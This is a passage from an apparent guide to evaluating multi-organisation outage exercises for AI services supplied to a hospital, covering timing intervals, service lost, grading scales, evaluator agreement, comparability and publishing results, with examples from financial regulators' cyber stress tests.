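The intervals from detection to restoration don't overlap, so evaluators can add them up. A recovery time objective starts at the failure, so they should compare it with the total, not the last interval.

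Financial regulators already have definitions for some of these events. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates them, published a common format for incident reports called FIRE. The FSB designed it mainly for financial firms reporting to authorities, but suppliers can also use it to inform their customers. FIRE has fields for when an incident occurred, when the company detected it, when service returned and when the company closed the case, and for the times of the current and next reports. It has no field for the time of an acknowledgement or a decision, so a company could fill in the times correctly without recording that an alert had gone unanswered for 13 minutes.

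FIRE's rules also allow a company to resolve an incident before detecting it. For example, a model provider could replace a faulty version in a routine update and learn a week later that the old one had been leaving out allergies. Measuring repair time from detection would then give a negative number. Evaluators should measure from when the fault began, even if they have to work out that time afterwards.

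### Clocks, logs and notes

Clock errors matter most at handovers, because timing a handover involves two organisations' clocks. The cloud company sent its alert at 09:24 and the model provider acknowledged it at 09:31. If the cloud company's clock had been eight minutes fast, its log would have shown the alert leaving at 09:32, a minute after the provider replied, and somebody would have noticed. A clock four minutes fast is more dangerous, because the seven-minute wait would appear as a believable three minutes.

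Most servers correct their clocks automatically, but wall clocks, telephone systems and evaluators' watches may not. Before the exercise starts, the control team can announce the time on a call while each evaluator writes down what every relevant clock shows. Afterwards, they can correct the recorded times for any differences. Everyone should record times in UTC.

Logs and notes also differ in precision. A message log may be accurate to the second, while an evaluator's note of "about 10:35" may be off by five minutes. The time to decide could then be anywhere from 25 to 35 minutes and the time to restore from 30 to 40, but the 65-minute total is reliable. An older version of the STIX format, documented by the STIX Project, records how precise each incident time is, a practice worth copying.

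A log can show that an alert reached a telephone, but not that anybody understood it. Decisions rarely leave a log entry except for the first command that carries them out. Evaluators should therefore use logs to establish what machines did, and notes to establish what people knew and decided. If a log and a note give different times for the same event, evaluators should keep both until the debrief. Ranganathan and colleagues similarly combined sources in their study of Microsoft's incidents. They used the incident system, runtime logs and written reviews, and checked the entries with engineers.

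*Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020), the US federal manual for emergency exercises, calls this step event reconstruction. It tells evaluators to establish who did what, when, where and how, and to leave why for a later step. This order is sensible because people who have already settled on a cause tend to remember event times that fit it.

Sometimes the end event never happens. For example, the model provider may give its acknowledgement at 09:31 but still not have sent its warning by 10:15, when the control team has to send it instead. The evaluators should then record "not sent within 44 minutes" and mark all later times as following help from the control team. They also need separate labels for events that nobody recorded and events that the exercise didn't test.

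Leaving out missing events can make a poor result look excellent. Suppose five customers receive an alert. Three acknowledge it after 5, 8 and 11 minutes, and two don't reply within the hour. The average of the three replies is 8 minutes, but it leaves out 40% of the customers. The median for all five is 11 minutes, because the two missing replies rank as the slowest. If a third customer had also failed to reply within the hour, the median could fairly be reported as "more than 60 minutes".

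### How three met targets became a missed limit

The exercise divides into six intervals:

| Interval | Measure | Minutes | Whose target covered it | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 to 09:24 | Notify | 24 | Cloud company | 30 |
| 09:24 to 09:31 | Acknowledge | 7 | Nobody's | None |
| 09:31 to 09:52 | Notify | 21 | Model provider | 30 |
| 09:52 to 10:05 | Acknowledge | 13 | Nobody's | None |
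| 10:05 to 10:35 | Decide | 30 | Software supplier | 75 for this interval and the next |
| 10:35 to 11:10 | Restore | 35 | Software supplier | See above |

24 + 7 + 21 + 13 + 30 + 35 = 130 minutes

The cloud company and the model provider each finished with time to spare, and the software supplier took 65 of its 75 minutes. But nobody had checked the suppliers' targets against the 120-minute impact tolerance. The targets add up to 135 minutes, so all three suppliers could have met them and still missed the limit, even with instant handovers. The handovers took 20 minutes, and nobody was responsible for them.

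The targets also gave recipients no reason to acknowledge alerts quickly. The software supplier's 75 minutes began when it acknowledged the alert, so it could have waited another half hour to do so and still met its target. Measured from when the model provider sent the alert, its response took 78 minutes and would have missed the target.

The organisers can correct both problems by dividing the 120 minutes among the three organisations. They might give the cloud company 20 minutes, the model provider 25 and the software supplier 65, and keep 10 in reserve. The cloud company's clock starts with the fault, and each of the other clocks starts when the previous organisation sends its alert. Measured this way, the three would have taken 24, 28 and 78 minutes. All three would have been late, the software supplier by the most, at 13 minutes.

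The six intervals cover only the warning that led to action. A simulated doctor had already complained to the software supplier's help desk at 09:12, 53 minutes before the duty manager acknowledged the alert. If the help desk had told the manager at once and the supplier had then taken the same 65 minutes, the fallback would have started at 10:17, well within the limit. One complaint might not have persuaded the manager, but evaluators should record such early warnings even when nobody acts on them.

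The control team sent the cloud company its alarms at 09:00, so the exercise could test alerts but not how soon the company's own monitoring would have found the fault. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of Microsoft's generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for its other cloud services. The AI incidents also took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control, partly because many had to be passed from team to team. Evaluators should therefore record who noticed the fault first and how often each company passed it between teams.

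The incidents that Chen and colleagues studied date from June 2020 to February 2024, when nearly half of these AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring has probably improved since. But in 2025, Ranganathan and colleagues still listed low traffic as a reason for late detection. When few people use a service, few requests fail, and a monitor may take longer to raise an alarm. A detection time measured when traffic is low therefore needs a note of the traffic level.

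### Service lost

The hospital received no summaries for 130 minutes and 60% of its normal number for the next 170, until full service returned at 14:00. To calculate the service lost, evaluators multiply the length of each period by the share of service missing and add the results:

130 × 1 + 170 × 0.4 = 198 full-service minutes

At 40 summaries an hour, that is 132 summaries. Under FIRE, the downtime would be 300 minutes, because FIRE counts the whole period in which a service is fully or partly unavailable. The downtime would be the same if the fallback had never started, so it doesn't reflect that the software supplier delivered about a third of the normal work.

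The departments didn't share the loss evenly. Suppose the emergency department needs 24 of the 40 summaries an hour. It had first claim on the fallback, so it went without summaries for only the first 130 minutes and missed 52. The other departments received nothing for five hours and missed 80. Evaluators should report the two figures separately, because only the first is relevant to the emergency department's impact tolerance.

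The calculation also assumes that all 68 summaries the fallback wrote by 14:00 were usable. If doctors checked them all and rejected three, the total loss would rise to 135 summaries, or 202.5 full-service minutes. A bad summary that nobody catches is worse than a missing one because a doctor may act on it, so output quality needs its own line in the results.

That line matters most when a service keeps running. Shelby gives the example of a bank's credit model that scores every application on time while its decisions gradually get worse for a new group of customers. The service lost would count as zero, however many people the bank wrongly refused. In an exercise, the control team knows when it introduced the fault, so evaluators can time how long the outputs stayed below the pre-agreed standard before anyone acted.

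Data loss is simpler to measure. This exercise had none, because the hospital could send each record again. For the bank's card-dispute assistant, evaluators would compare the time of the last saved message in each conversation with the time of the fault.

### Grading what a clock can't measure

A manager who switches models after two minutes may have understood the situation or may have panicked. Evaluators need a rating to judge this, and the HSEEP scale is a reasonable one to use. The middle column below condenses the definitions in HSEEP's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2013). The last column applies them to an invented objective: within 30 minutes of acknowledging the alert, the duty manager decides whether to switch models, and follows the written plan.

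| Grade | HSEEP's meaning | What the evaluator would see |
|---|---|---|
| P: performed without challenges | Achieved the objective, with no harm to other work, no added safety risk and no breach of plans or laws | The manager decides in time, gives a reason and orders the fallback test |
| S: performed with some challenges | The same, but the evaluators found a way to do it better or faster | The manager does all this but first seeks an approval that the plan doesn't require |
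| M: performed with major challenges | Achieved the objective, but harmed other work, added a safety risk or breached a plan or law | The manager decides in time but tells the engineers to skip the fallback test |
| U: unable to be performed | Did not achieve the objective | The manager hasn't decided after 30 minutes, or somebody without the authority decides |

In the exercise, the manager took exactly 30 minutes and spent part of that time finding a director to approve the cost. If the plan left that approval to the manager, the grade is S.

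The names of the grades can mislead. P, S and M all mean that the organisation achieved its objective, and the difference between S and M depends on harm and rules, not speed. A fallback that works perfectly but starts after 130 minutes when the target was 120 gets a U, the same grade as one that never starts, so evaluators should print the measured time beside the grade. The distinction between P and S is also unreliable. An attentive evaluator can nearly always find something to improve, so a page of P grades may only reflect an inattentive evaluator.

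A clear grade depends on a clear objective. The HSEEP manual recommends targets that include a task, its size and a time limit. For the hospital, this could be "Within 120 minutes of losing the main model, supply acceptable summaries for at least 24 patients an hour." Without the size, a supplier could claim success after producing one summary.

Evaluators should grade a decision on what the manager knew when making it, because a reckless switch may turn out well and a careful one may fail through an unforeseeable fault. The simplest way to record that knowledge is to ask the manager for a one-sentence reason at the time and write it down. Evaluators may still disagree, so they should note the evidence for each grade.

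Participants can borrow the scale, but they can't simply combine their existing forms. According to HSEEP's *Developing Exercise Evaluation Guides*, a guide written for one organisation is "not transferable to any other organization". If the cloud company, the model provider and the software supplier each brought their own, nobody would grade the handovers between them. The control team should write one more guide for the whole chain, with the hospital's impact tolerance as its main target.

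The HSEEP scale is old but still in use. The Transportation Research Board's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026) uses the same four grades for individual tasks, followed by a total. A joint exercise is better off without the total, because one failed handover can go unnoticed when it is combined with five good grades.

The time that paperwork takes is a good reason to keep the guide short. In June 2026, the US emergency management agency, FEMA, asked for comments on extending the use of HSEEP's standard forms, including those for after-action reports. FEMA estimates in the Federal Register (2026) that state, local and tribal governments will submit 471 responses a year and spend 14,458 hours on them, or about 31 hours per response.

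### Measures proposed for frontier AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an early-warning system for the AI models that developers use inside their own companies. A government clearinghouse would sort reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches and pass them to expert groups, which would organise the response. Mehta wants to test the system with exercises simulating events such as a compromised training pipeline or an insider's attempt to steal from a developer. Evaluators would measure time to triage, uptake of mitigations, duration of compromise and quality of disclosure.

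Nobody has run these exercises yet, and the proposal names the four measures without defining them. The definitions below are one way to make the measures usable.

| Measure | Possible definition | Can evaluators observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time to triage | From receiving a report to giving it a severity level and an owner | Yes, from the clearinghouse's log |
| Uptake of mitigations | Share of the organisations that need a fix and have applied it by a deadline | Yes, if evaluators check the practice systems |
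| Duration of compromise | From the attacker's first access to the attacker's removal | Exactly in an exercise, often only roughly in a real attack |
| Quality of disclosure | Share of required facts that are present, correct and understood by recipients | Partly; someone has to judge clarity |

Time to triage is the easiest measure to observe and probably the least informative, because a clerk could give every report a severity level within a minute without assessing it. Evaluators should also count how many of those levels later turned out to be wrong.

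The hard part of measuring uptake of a fix is deciding whom to count. If the fix applies only to customers who let the model use tools, a hospital that doesn't allow tool use has made no mistake by ignoring it. Evaluators should also test whether the fix is in place, since some participants will report it as applied when they have only scheduled it.

Evaluators can measure duration of compromise more exactly in an exercise than in a real attack, because the control team knows when it let the attacker in. After a real attack, investigators may never find the first access. The measure does not apply to an ordinary outage, but evaluators can use a version of it for the faulty update by timing how long bad summaries kept reaching the ward.

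Disclosure is the hardest part of the chain's performance to rate, but it is worth the effort. Evaluators can check an alert against the agreed list of fields and what the sender knew at the time, then ask a recipient to explain the alert.

All four measures fit the security incidents Mehta has in mind. None would show that the hospital went without summaries for more than two hours, so a continuity exercise would still need the measures of service lost and output quality.

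### What targets do to behaviour

Some people who know they are being timed will put speed ahead of usefulness. In the exercise, the model provider could have cut its time to notify from 21 minutes to one by sending its customers the message "We are investigating an issue" at 09:32, but the software supplier wouldn't have known which service was affected or what to do. The provider might also send more alerts about faults that don't exist. Chen and colleagues found that 11.0% of Microsoft's generative AI incidents were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for its other services, so AI customers may already have more reason to ignore early warnings.

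Switching too hastily is more dangerous. If the software supplier's engineers had saved 15 minutes by skipping the test that exposed the missing medicines, the fallback would have started 115 minutes after the fault. That would have met the impact tolerance and counted as a better performance if only time were measured, but doctors would have received 74 summaries by 14:00, some with no medicines listed.

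A supplier can also meet a time limit with a fallback that is far too small. A fallback that started after 110 minutes at 10% of normal volume would meet the 120-minute limit, but by 14:00 the hospital would have lost 110 + 190 × 0.9 = 281 full-service minutes, compared with 198 under the slower, larger fallback.

The best protection is to report each time next to a second measure that gets worse when people cut corners.

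| Time measured | How to improve it badly | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Send an early alert with nothing in it | Time until customers know which service is affected and what to do; share of alerts later withdrawn |
| Acknowledge | Reply without reading | Share of recipients who take the right first step |
| Decide | Switch at every warning | Grade for the decision; number of unnecessary switches |
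| Restore | Skip the quality test or start a tiny fallback | Output quality and service lost |

The acknowledgement measure shows why the second column is needed. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, warns that engineers with a target for acknowledging alerts will acknowledge them quickly but may not deal with them. The warning is plausible, even though Rootly has a commercial interest in the subject.

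Managers may still want a single figure, usually mean time to recovery. In their talk *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, De Vesine and Luck, engineers at the software company Datadog, argue that this average produces "spurious insights and perverse incentives". Davidovič, in the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, used simulated incidents to show that such averages are a poor basis for decisions. Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, thinks the critics go too far when they tell organisations to stop using recovery times altogether, and set out to calculate how many incidents it takes to detect a real change. One exercise has only one recovery time, so there is nothing to average. The six intervals are more useful because they show where the time went.

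Organisations can also make their results look better by choosing convenient definitions. Mehta expects AI developers to do this with safety scores, as banks did when they used their own models to calculate how risky their assets were. One proposed remedy is to publish a company's own figure next to one calculated by a standard method, and exercise organisers can do the same. The software supplier would report 65 minutes, counted from its acknowledgement, and the control team would print 78 beside it, counted from when the alert was sent. The supplier could then explain the 13-minute difference, and the model provider might have to acknowledge that it had sent the alert to an unmonitored inbox.

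## Comparing results between organisations and exercises

Suppose a second hospital and its suppliers hold a similar exercise and have their fallback running after 95 minutes, compared with 130 in the first hospital's exercise. The two times cover different work. The second group's control team began by telling every player that a cloud region had failed, so nobody had to find the fault or pass on a warning. In the first exercise, the software supplier took 65 minutes to get the fallback running after it acknowledged the warning, so the second group was 30 minutes slower on the work that both groups did.

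### Why two scores may not be comparable

At least five conditions can change a result even when the organisations are equally well prepared. The organisers should report all of them beside the score.

| Condition | How it can change the result | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Players who know the cause skip the diagnosis | How long the failure lasted, what players knew at the start, how much capacity the fallback had |
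| Notice | People update their contact lists the week before | How much warning players had of the date and the scenario |
| Staffing | Specialists are at their desks on a Tuesday morning but not on a Sunday night | The hour, the number on duty, and whether they were the usual people |
| Realism | Describing a switch takes less time than making one | The type of exercise and the load on the systems |
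| Position in the chain | A hospital can't act on a warning that its suppliers haven't sent | When each organisation could first have known of the fault |

Realism differs between countries as well as between exercises. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts the American focus on tabletop exercises with the British practice of attacking banks' real systems. In 2025 British regulators were still finding gaps in firms' basic defences. An American bank that discussed a similar attack in a tabletop exercise might have scored better, but only because nobody had tested its systems.

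An organisation's position in the supply chain is the hardest condition to correct for. Evaluators can time each organisation's response from when it receives the warning, but a late or vague warning also makes the next decision harder. It is therefore usually safer to compare hospitals with hospitals and cloud companies with cloud companies.

The organisers should also report how many objectives they tested, which ones they left out, how much help the control team gave and who employed the evaluators. Without this information, readers shouldn't compare the scores.

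### Shared events

Reporting the conditions explains some differences but doesn't remove them. A better remedy is to make part of every exercise the same. Exam boards do something similar when they repeat a few questions from one year to the next, so that they can tell a harder paper from weaker candidates. Each group in an AI exercise could spend the first 90 minutes on a set of shared events such as these:

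- The model provider's service slows down, but its status page shows no fault.
- Three summaries in a batch of 60 leave out an allergy.
- An alert tells customers to switch models, and the provider withdraws it 15 minutes later.

Each group then plays its own scenario, which it can tailor to its weaknesses. The shared events should come first, because players who have already spent a morning on a cloud failure will be more tired and more suspicious than players who haven't.

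When organisations are tested on the same event, the same rules should apply to each of them. Every control team should send the same words through the same kind of channel, give the same answers to likely questions and wait equally long before helping. *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (Baudino, 2026) describes such a rule in a test by Denmark's financial supervisor. In the scenario, an attack disabled a company that ran critical computer systems for the banks. The supervisor told the banks that a repair would take about a week and that they couldn't assume they could restore the systems themselves. Without this rule, a bank that assumed a recovery within a day could have looked better prepared than one that planned for the whole week.

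Baudino also points out that organisers can compare versions of a scenario that differ only in severity, such as how long a failure lasts or how many organisations it affects, but that comparison becomes harder when they change the target of the attack. All groups could therefore play a two-hour outage and then the same outage extended to two days.

Suppose a spring exercise ends with 12 of 20 objectives met, and an autumn exercise with different organisations ends with 16 of 20. In each exercise, 10 of the objectives belong to the shared events, and both groups meet 7 of them. The whole difference comes from the other events, where the spring group met 5 of 10 objectives and the autumn group met 9. The spring group probably had a harder scenario, although it may also have been weaker at whatever that scenario tested.

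Shared events lose their value once players know them. Organisers can change the names, times and symptoms while keeping the same problem, but they can't be sure the new version is equally hard. Having everyone play at once avoids this problem. Locked Shields, a cyber defence exercise run by a NATO-accredited centre, had 16 defending teams and more than 4,000 participants in 2026, according to AWS, which supported it. An AI exercise would need far fewer people, but each group would need its own control team, trained to follow the same rules.

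### Agreement between evaluators

Even identical events produce different scores if one evaluator is stricter than another. The organisers can test this by having two evaluators rate the same performance separately. Suppose they judge 40 objectives as met or not met:

| | Second evaluator: met | Second evaluator: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator: met | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| First evaluator: not met | 5 | 8 | 13 |
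| Total | 27 | 13 | 40 |

Both evaluators count 27 of the 40 objectives as met, but they disagree about 10 objectives. Comparing only their total scores would miss this disagreement.

They agree on 30 objectives, or 75%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because two people who each say "met" about two thirds of the time will often say it together. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

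κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To find the chance agreement, the organisers multiply the evaluators' shares of "met", do the same for "not met", and add the results:

(27/40 × 27/40) + (13/40 × 13/40) ≈ 0.561

κ = (0.75 − 0.561) ÷ (1 − 0.561) ≈ 0.43

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These evaluators scored 0.43, which is 43% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A common rule of thumb calls anything from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but the boundaries are arbitrary. This level of agreement is good enough to start a useful discussion in a debrief but too low for ranking organisations. The estimate is also imprecise: with only 40 objectives, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.12 and 0.74.

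Training can raise agreement between evaluators. They rate a recording of an old exercise separately, then go through every disagreement. They might find that most disagreements concern alerts that went out on time but named the wrong model version. The organisers can settle this by rewriting the objective as "Within 30 minutes, send an alert that names the affected service and version correctly." If clearer wording settled six of the ten disagreements, three each way, agreement would rise to 90% and kappa to 0.77. The evaluators should then rate a different recording, since they might agree on the first one only because they remember the discussion.

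Kappa can be low even when evaluators usually agree, if nearly every objective is met. Suppose two evaluators both rate 36 of 40 objectives as met and disagree on the other four, with each rating two of those as met. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero because two people who almost always say "met" would agree about that often by chance. The organisers should therefore publish the table of ratings along with kappa. A high kappa doesn't prove that the ratings are right, either. For example, two evaluators from the same model provider might both rate its vague warning as clear.

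### Nine out of ten against seven out of ten

If one organisation meets 9 of its 10 objectives and another meets 7, that is very weak evidence that the first is better.

The two organisations missed four of 20 objectives between them. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 results into two groups of ten, and in 107,536 of them the misses split three to one or more unevenly. Fisher's exact test divides the second number by the first, giving a p-value of about 0.58. If the two organisations were equally good, luck alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

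That doesn't show they are equally good. An organisation that meets 7 of 10 objectives could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The difference between 5 out of 10 in the spring exercise and 9 out of 10 in the autumn exercise could also be due to chance, with a p-value of about 0.14.

With the same percentages and 50 objectives each, the scores would be 45 and 35, and the p-value would fall to about 0.02. But adding objectives to a single exercise helps less than this suggests, because objectives tend to fail together. One wrong telephone number could cause an organisation to miss its targets for acknowledging an alert, choosing a response and starting the fallback. Repeating a short drill on several days gives better evidence than splitting one morning's exercise into 50 objectives.

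League tables make the problem worse. If ten equally good organisations each have an 80% chance of meeting each of ten objectives, there is a 72% chance that at least one will meet six or fewer. Readers would naturally conclude that the lowest-ranked organisation was badly run.

### What an average hides

When an alert has to pass through five organisations, their average score can look respectable even if no alerts get through. If four of them pass on every alert and the fifth passes on none, the average is 80% but no alert reaches the doctor. If each passes on 80% of the alerts it receives, independently of the others, the average is still 80% but only about a third of alerts arrive (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

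The organisers should therefore report both an end-to-end result, such as the share of alerts that reached a doctor in time, and the score of the weakest link. The end-to-end result includes handovers that no organisation is responsible for and any backup route that made up for a failure. The separate scores are still needed to show which organisation needs to improve. The end-to-end result also shouldn't be credited to any one member, because a software supplier with a prompt cloud company will look quicker than an equally good supplier with a slow one.

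An end-to-end result can also expose decisions that are sensible for one organisation but bad for the rest. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) reports that some participants in the Bank of England's test chose to process no transactions during the simulated disruption, because processing some would have made it harder to match up the records afterwards. Each of these firms could have scored well for keeping its own records accurate, even though its customers were left waiting for their money.

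Baudino draws the same distinction for supervisors. An authority can add up the losses in a test of banks' capital, but a cyber stress test has no single number to add up, so the authority has to examine whether the firms' responses would work together.

### How the Bank of England does it

The Bank of England has run a voluntary cyber and operational resilience stress test every two years since 2022, inviting important firms in rotation. The test was called the cyber stress test until 2025. The Bank tells firms to assume that their defences have already failed and to use their own data to work out how they would respond. In 2024 the firms also attended workshops to discuss their answers. Baudino adds that each firm's board reviewed its report, which supervisors could also see.

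In the 2022 scenario, an attacker with help from an insider changed the payee details at two firms at once, so that retail payments went to the wrong accounts. The firms confirmed the attack outside business hours. Breeden and Mackinnon (2023), in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, explain that the Bank treated the test as exploratory and didn't pass or fail anyone. Firms could adapt the scenario to their own business as long as it stayed equally severe, which made the test more useful to each firm but the answers harder to compare.

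Breeden and Mackinnon reported that firms needed to be able to take joint decisions at night, prepare public messages in advance and check that their fallback payment systems had enough capacity. The Bank's impact tolerance for the financial system had been that payments should go through on the day they are due. The test results suggested that rushing to meet this deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it, and that firms might be unable to restore a service until a supplier had recovered. The Bank therefore revised the tolerance to allow for both. The second problem is likely to be common for AI services.

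The 2024 test had three versions of an attack on the settlement of wholesale transactions: suspected, confirmed and longer-lasting. FIN.'s *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* reported that participants had mature response capabilities but didn't fully understand the system-wide impact tolerance or how a disruption could lead to financial instability. Regulation Tomorrow adds that customer relationship managers, who may be the first to hear of a problem, didn't always know the industry's plan for a joint response.

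Some firms also thought their duty to treat customers fairly prevented them from processing the most important payments first. The Financial Conduct Authority replied that rigidly processing payments in order of arrival was more likely to breach that duty. A model provider reluctant to put emergency summaries ahead of billing letters could raise the same objection, and it would help to have an answer before an outage.

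The Bank of England's tests can't show whether British firms improved between 2022 and 2024, because the scenario, the market and many of the participants changed. The Bank designed the test to find weaknesses in the sector and help firms deal with them, so this isn't really a fault. Repeating a few events in each round would let it measure progress as well.

The European Central Bank's 2024 test was better suited to comparing firms. Baudino reports that it covered 109 banks, each of which had to assume that an attack had badly damaged its core systems' databases. The ECB inspected 28 of them on site to check their answers. With so many banks, a supervisor can look for outliers, such as a bank that expects to recover much faster than its peers and may be too optimistic. Baudino warns that firms tend to report meeting their recovery objectives "by default", which is a good reason for inspections.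 But each bank assumed the rest of the industry was working normally, so the ECB couldn't see how one bank's failure would affect another.

The Bank of England can check banks' paper estimates from its 2026 test against their performance in that year's industry simulation, because the two scenarios are aligned. If a bank estimates that it would recover in four hours but takes nine in the simulation, the Bank of England will learn how far to trust such estimates.

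Business Quarter reports that the 2027 test, which will add frontier AI, will examine how institutions and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. As with the authorities' December exercise, it is unclear whether this includes the loss of an AI model that firms use themselves. If the test starts in April, as the 2026 one did, the findings on cloud failure will come too late to shape its design, because they are due in summer 2027.

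### Publishing the results

Customers have good reason to want results that name each organisation. A hospital choosing between two model providers can compare their prices but has no good way to compare how they handle a failure. Baudino cites research finding that firms invest too little in cybersecurity partly because customers can't see how secure the firms are. Naming is also normal in other kinds of test. For example, the Bank of England published results for individual banks from its 2025 test of bank capital.

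Capital is much easier to compare, though, because every bank reports it in the same units under the same rules. Exercise results depend on all the conditions in the first table, and a published ranking of ten organisations could be mostly luck. A ranking would also reward companies for demanding an easy scenario. If participation is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide could stay away.

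Supervisors worry most about attackers. Baudino explains that they disclose very little about cyber stress tests because the details could show an attacker where a firm is weak. Their caution is reasonable, although the paper gives no example of an attacker using published results. The concern is weaker for ordinary outages. An attacker could use the fact that a hospital has no fallback, but would gain very little from knowing that its supplier took 78 minutes to start a fallback.

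The best evidence for keeping results confidential comes from the ECB's test, from which only general conclusions were published. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that after the ECB announced the test, banks that had lagged behind increased their investment in cybersecurity by about 80% relative to their peers. So a test can change behaviour even if each bank's results aren't made public. The study didn't compare this with a test that named banks, so naming them might have had a larger effect.

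The effect was also stronger among lagging banks under intense supervision, which suggests they were responding to the supervisor. Most model providers have no supervisor. If their results stay confidential, the pressure has to come from customers, who therefore need to see more than bank customers do.

Organisers have several choices between full secrecy and a public ranking:

| Choice | Who learns what | Main weakness |
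|---|---|---|
| Private comparison | Each organisation sees its own result and the range for similar ones | Customers learn nothing |
| Grouped findings | The public sees common weaknesses without names | Small groups are easy to identify |
| Two levels of detail | The public sees a summary, and selected readers see the details | Somebody has to decide who qualifies |
| Voluntary disclosure | Each organisation may publish its own result | Those that did well are the most likely to do so |
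| Disclosure to customers | Customers see their own supplier's result in confidence | Leaks become more likely as the number of customers grows |

British regulators have begun to publish more of the findings from CBEST, their programme of simulated attacks on financial firms' live systems. They published the covering letter to the Bank of England's *2022 CBEST thematic findings* but kept the detailed appendix private. They released the next year's themes more widely, which Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* welcomed as a statement about the importance of cyber resilience. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* combines findings from banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure firms, and suggests that boards use them to question their security managers.

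Grouping results hides individual organisations less well in AI because there are few large model providers. If organisers publish the average recovery time of three providers, any two of them can combine their figures to work out the third's. Even reporting that "one provider failed to warn its customers" might let customers guess which one it was. The organisers could group model providers with cloud companies, or publish the weakness without saying how many providers had it.

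Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Bank of England relaxed the confidentiality rules for its 2024 stress test after publishing the findings, and encouraged firms to share their experience with customers and industry groups. This kind of voluntary disclosure lets a hospital or a bank ask its supplier directly, and it learns something even if the supplier refuses to answer.

Organisers of a joint AI exercise should probably give each supplier's results, and the conditions in which they were obtained, to the customers that depend on that supplier, and publish grouped findings for everyone else. They could withhold details of any security weakness until the supplier has fixed it. They should publish named rankings only when the organisations have faced the same events, the evaluators' scores agree closely and the differences between results are too large to be due to chance.

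Public bodies should be careful about promising secrecy. In October 2023 the Canadian government held an exercise, Cy-Phy 23, for companies and agencies that run critical infrastructure. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, used an access-to-information request to obtain a senior official's briefing note on the weaknesses the exercise had exposed. After several delays, the government published the after-action report the following July. The report criticised siloed thinking and too much attention to digital defences at the expense of the real-world consequences of a failure. These criticisms name no company, and organisations that had never heard of the exercise could learn from them.

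## Turning findings into repairs, and the evidence that exercises help

One criticism in the Canadian report, "siloed thinking", is hard to act on because it doesn't specify what should change. "Communication was slow" has the same problem. Somebody has to turn each important observation into a task that one organisation can finish and another can check.

### From a finding to a repair

In the invented exercise, the software supplier took 13 minutes to acknowledge the model provider's warning. Suppose the warning went to an inbox that nobody monitors, and an employee happened to open it. The repair record could look like this:

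| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Both companies' message logs, and the address on the provider's contact list |
| Cause | The address belonged to a buyer who has left, and the duty team can't change it |
| Responsible organisation | The software supplier, through its head of operations |
| Deadline | 14 days for a working contact, 90 days for the whole repair |
| Proof of completion | The provider's list shows the new contact, and still shows it after the next monthly update |
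| Retest | Five unannounced alerts at different hours, each acknowledged within ten minutes |

"The provider's contact list was out of date" would be a poor entry for the cause, because it suggests that the provider should correct the list, which it can't do. Only the customer's account administrator may change a contact. This is a sensible precaution, since an attacker who could redirect alerts could stop the customer from seeing them. At the software supplier, the administrator works in purchasing and doesn't know who is on duty. The supplier also buys its access through a reseller, whose records overwrite the provider's list every month. If the supplier only corrected the address, the old one would be back within weeks.

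Four organisations therefore have something to change:

| Organisation | Change |
|---|---|
| Software supplier | Replace the buyer's address with the duty telephone number and an address that sets off the team's alarm; let the duty manager edit both |
| Reseller | Correct its own record, so that the monthly update stops restoring the old address |
| Model provider | Store two contacts for each customer, test them every quarter and telephone if neither replies |
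| Hospital | Give the software supplier its own duty number and ask for the retest results |

The software supplier should be responsible for the finding as a whole, because it deals with all the others and can chase them.

The record needs a retest as well as a screenshot of the new address, because the screenshot shows only that somebody typed it in. One successful alert isn't enough either, since if half of all alerts got a prompt reply before the repair, a single prompt reply afterwards could easily be luck. Five in a row would happen only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵) if the repair had changed nothing.

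An exercise can produce 40 findings, and nobody will do all this for each one. The organisers could start with any fault that would breach the impact tolerance by itself, then add a few that are cheap to fix.

### When the cause lies with an absent organisation

The reseller didn't take part in the exercise, so the participants have heard only one side. They should mark the cause as provisional, and the software supplier, which has the contract, should send the reseller the logs and a specific request. The reseller may reply that the provider's system causes the overwriting.

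Participants can't set a deadline for a company that never agreed to one, but they can adopt a temporary measure themselves. The model provider could keep a separate emergency list that the monthly update doesn't affect. If the reseller refuses to help, the supplier can ask for the change when the contract comes up for renewal, buy from someone else or make the temporary measure permanent.

Findings about a simulated organisation need more caution. Before the cloud company buys more spares because of the simulated ten-day wait for parts, it should ask the real hardware supplier how long delivery would take.

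### The shared report and its annexes

The after-action report can have a shared version for all participants and a confidential annex for each organisation. The shared version contains the agreed timeline, the measured times, the failed handovers and the list of repairs. Each annex covers security weaknesses, capacity figures and problems that affect only that organisation.

Some findings belong in both the shared version and the annex. The shared version might state that the software supplier will replace its emergency contact within 14 days. The annex might add that the departed buyer's account still works, a security weakness the other participants don't need to know about. As a rule, any repair that another organisation relies on should go in the shared version, even if the explanation stays in the annex. Both entries should have the same reference number.

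Public inquiries sometimes split their findings in a similar way. The chair of the inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing kept part of the evidence in a closed report but released recommendations relating to it, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Manchester Arena Inquiry Monitored Recommendation hearings*.

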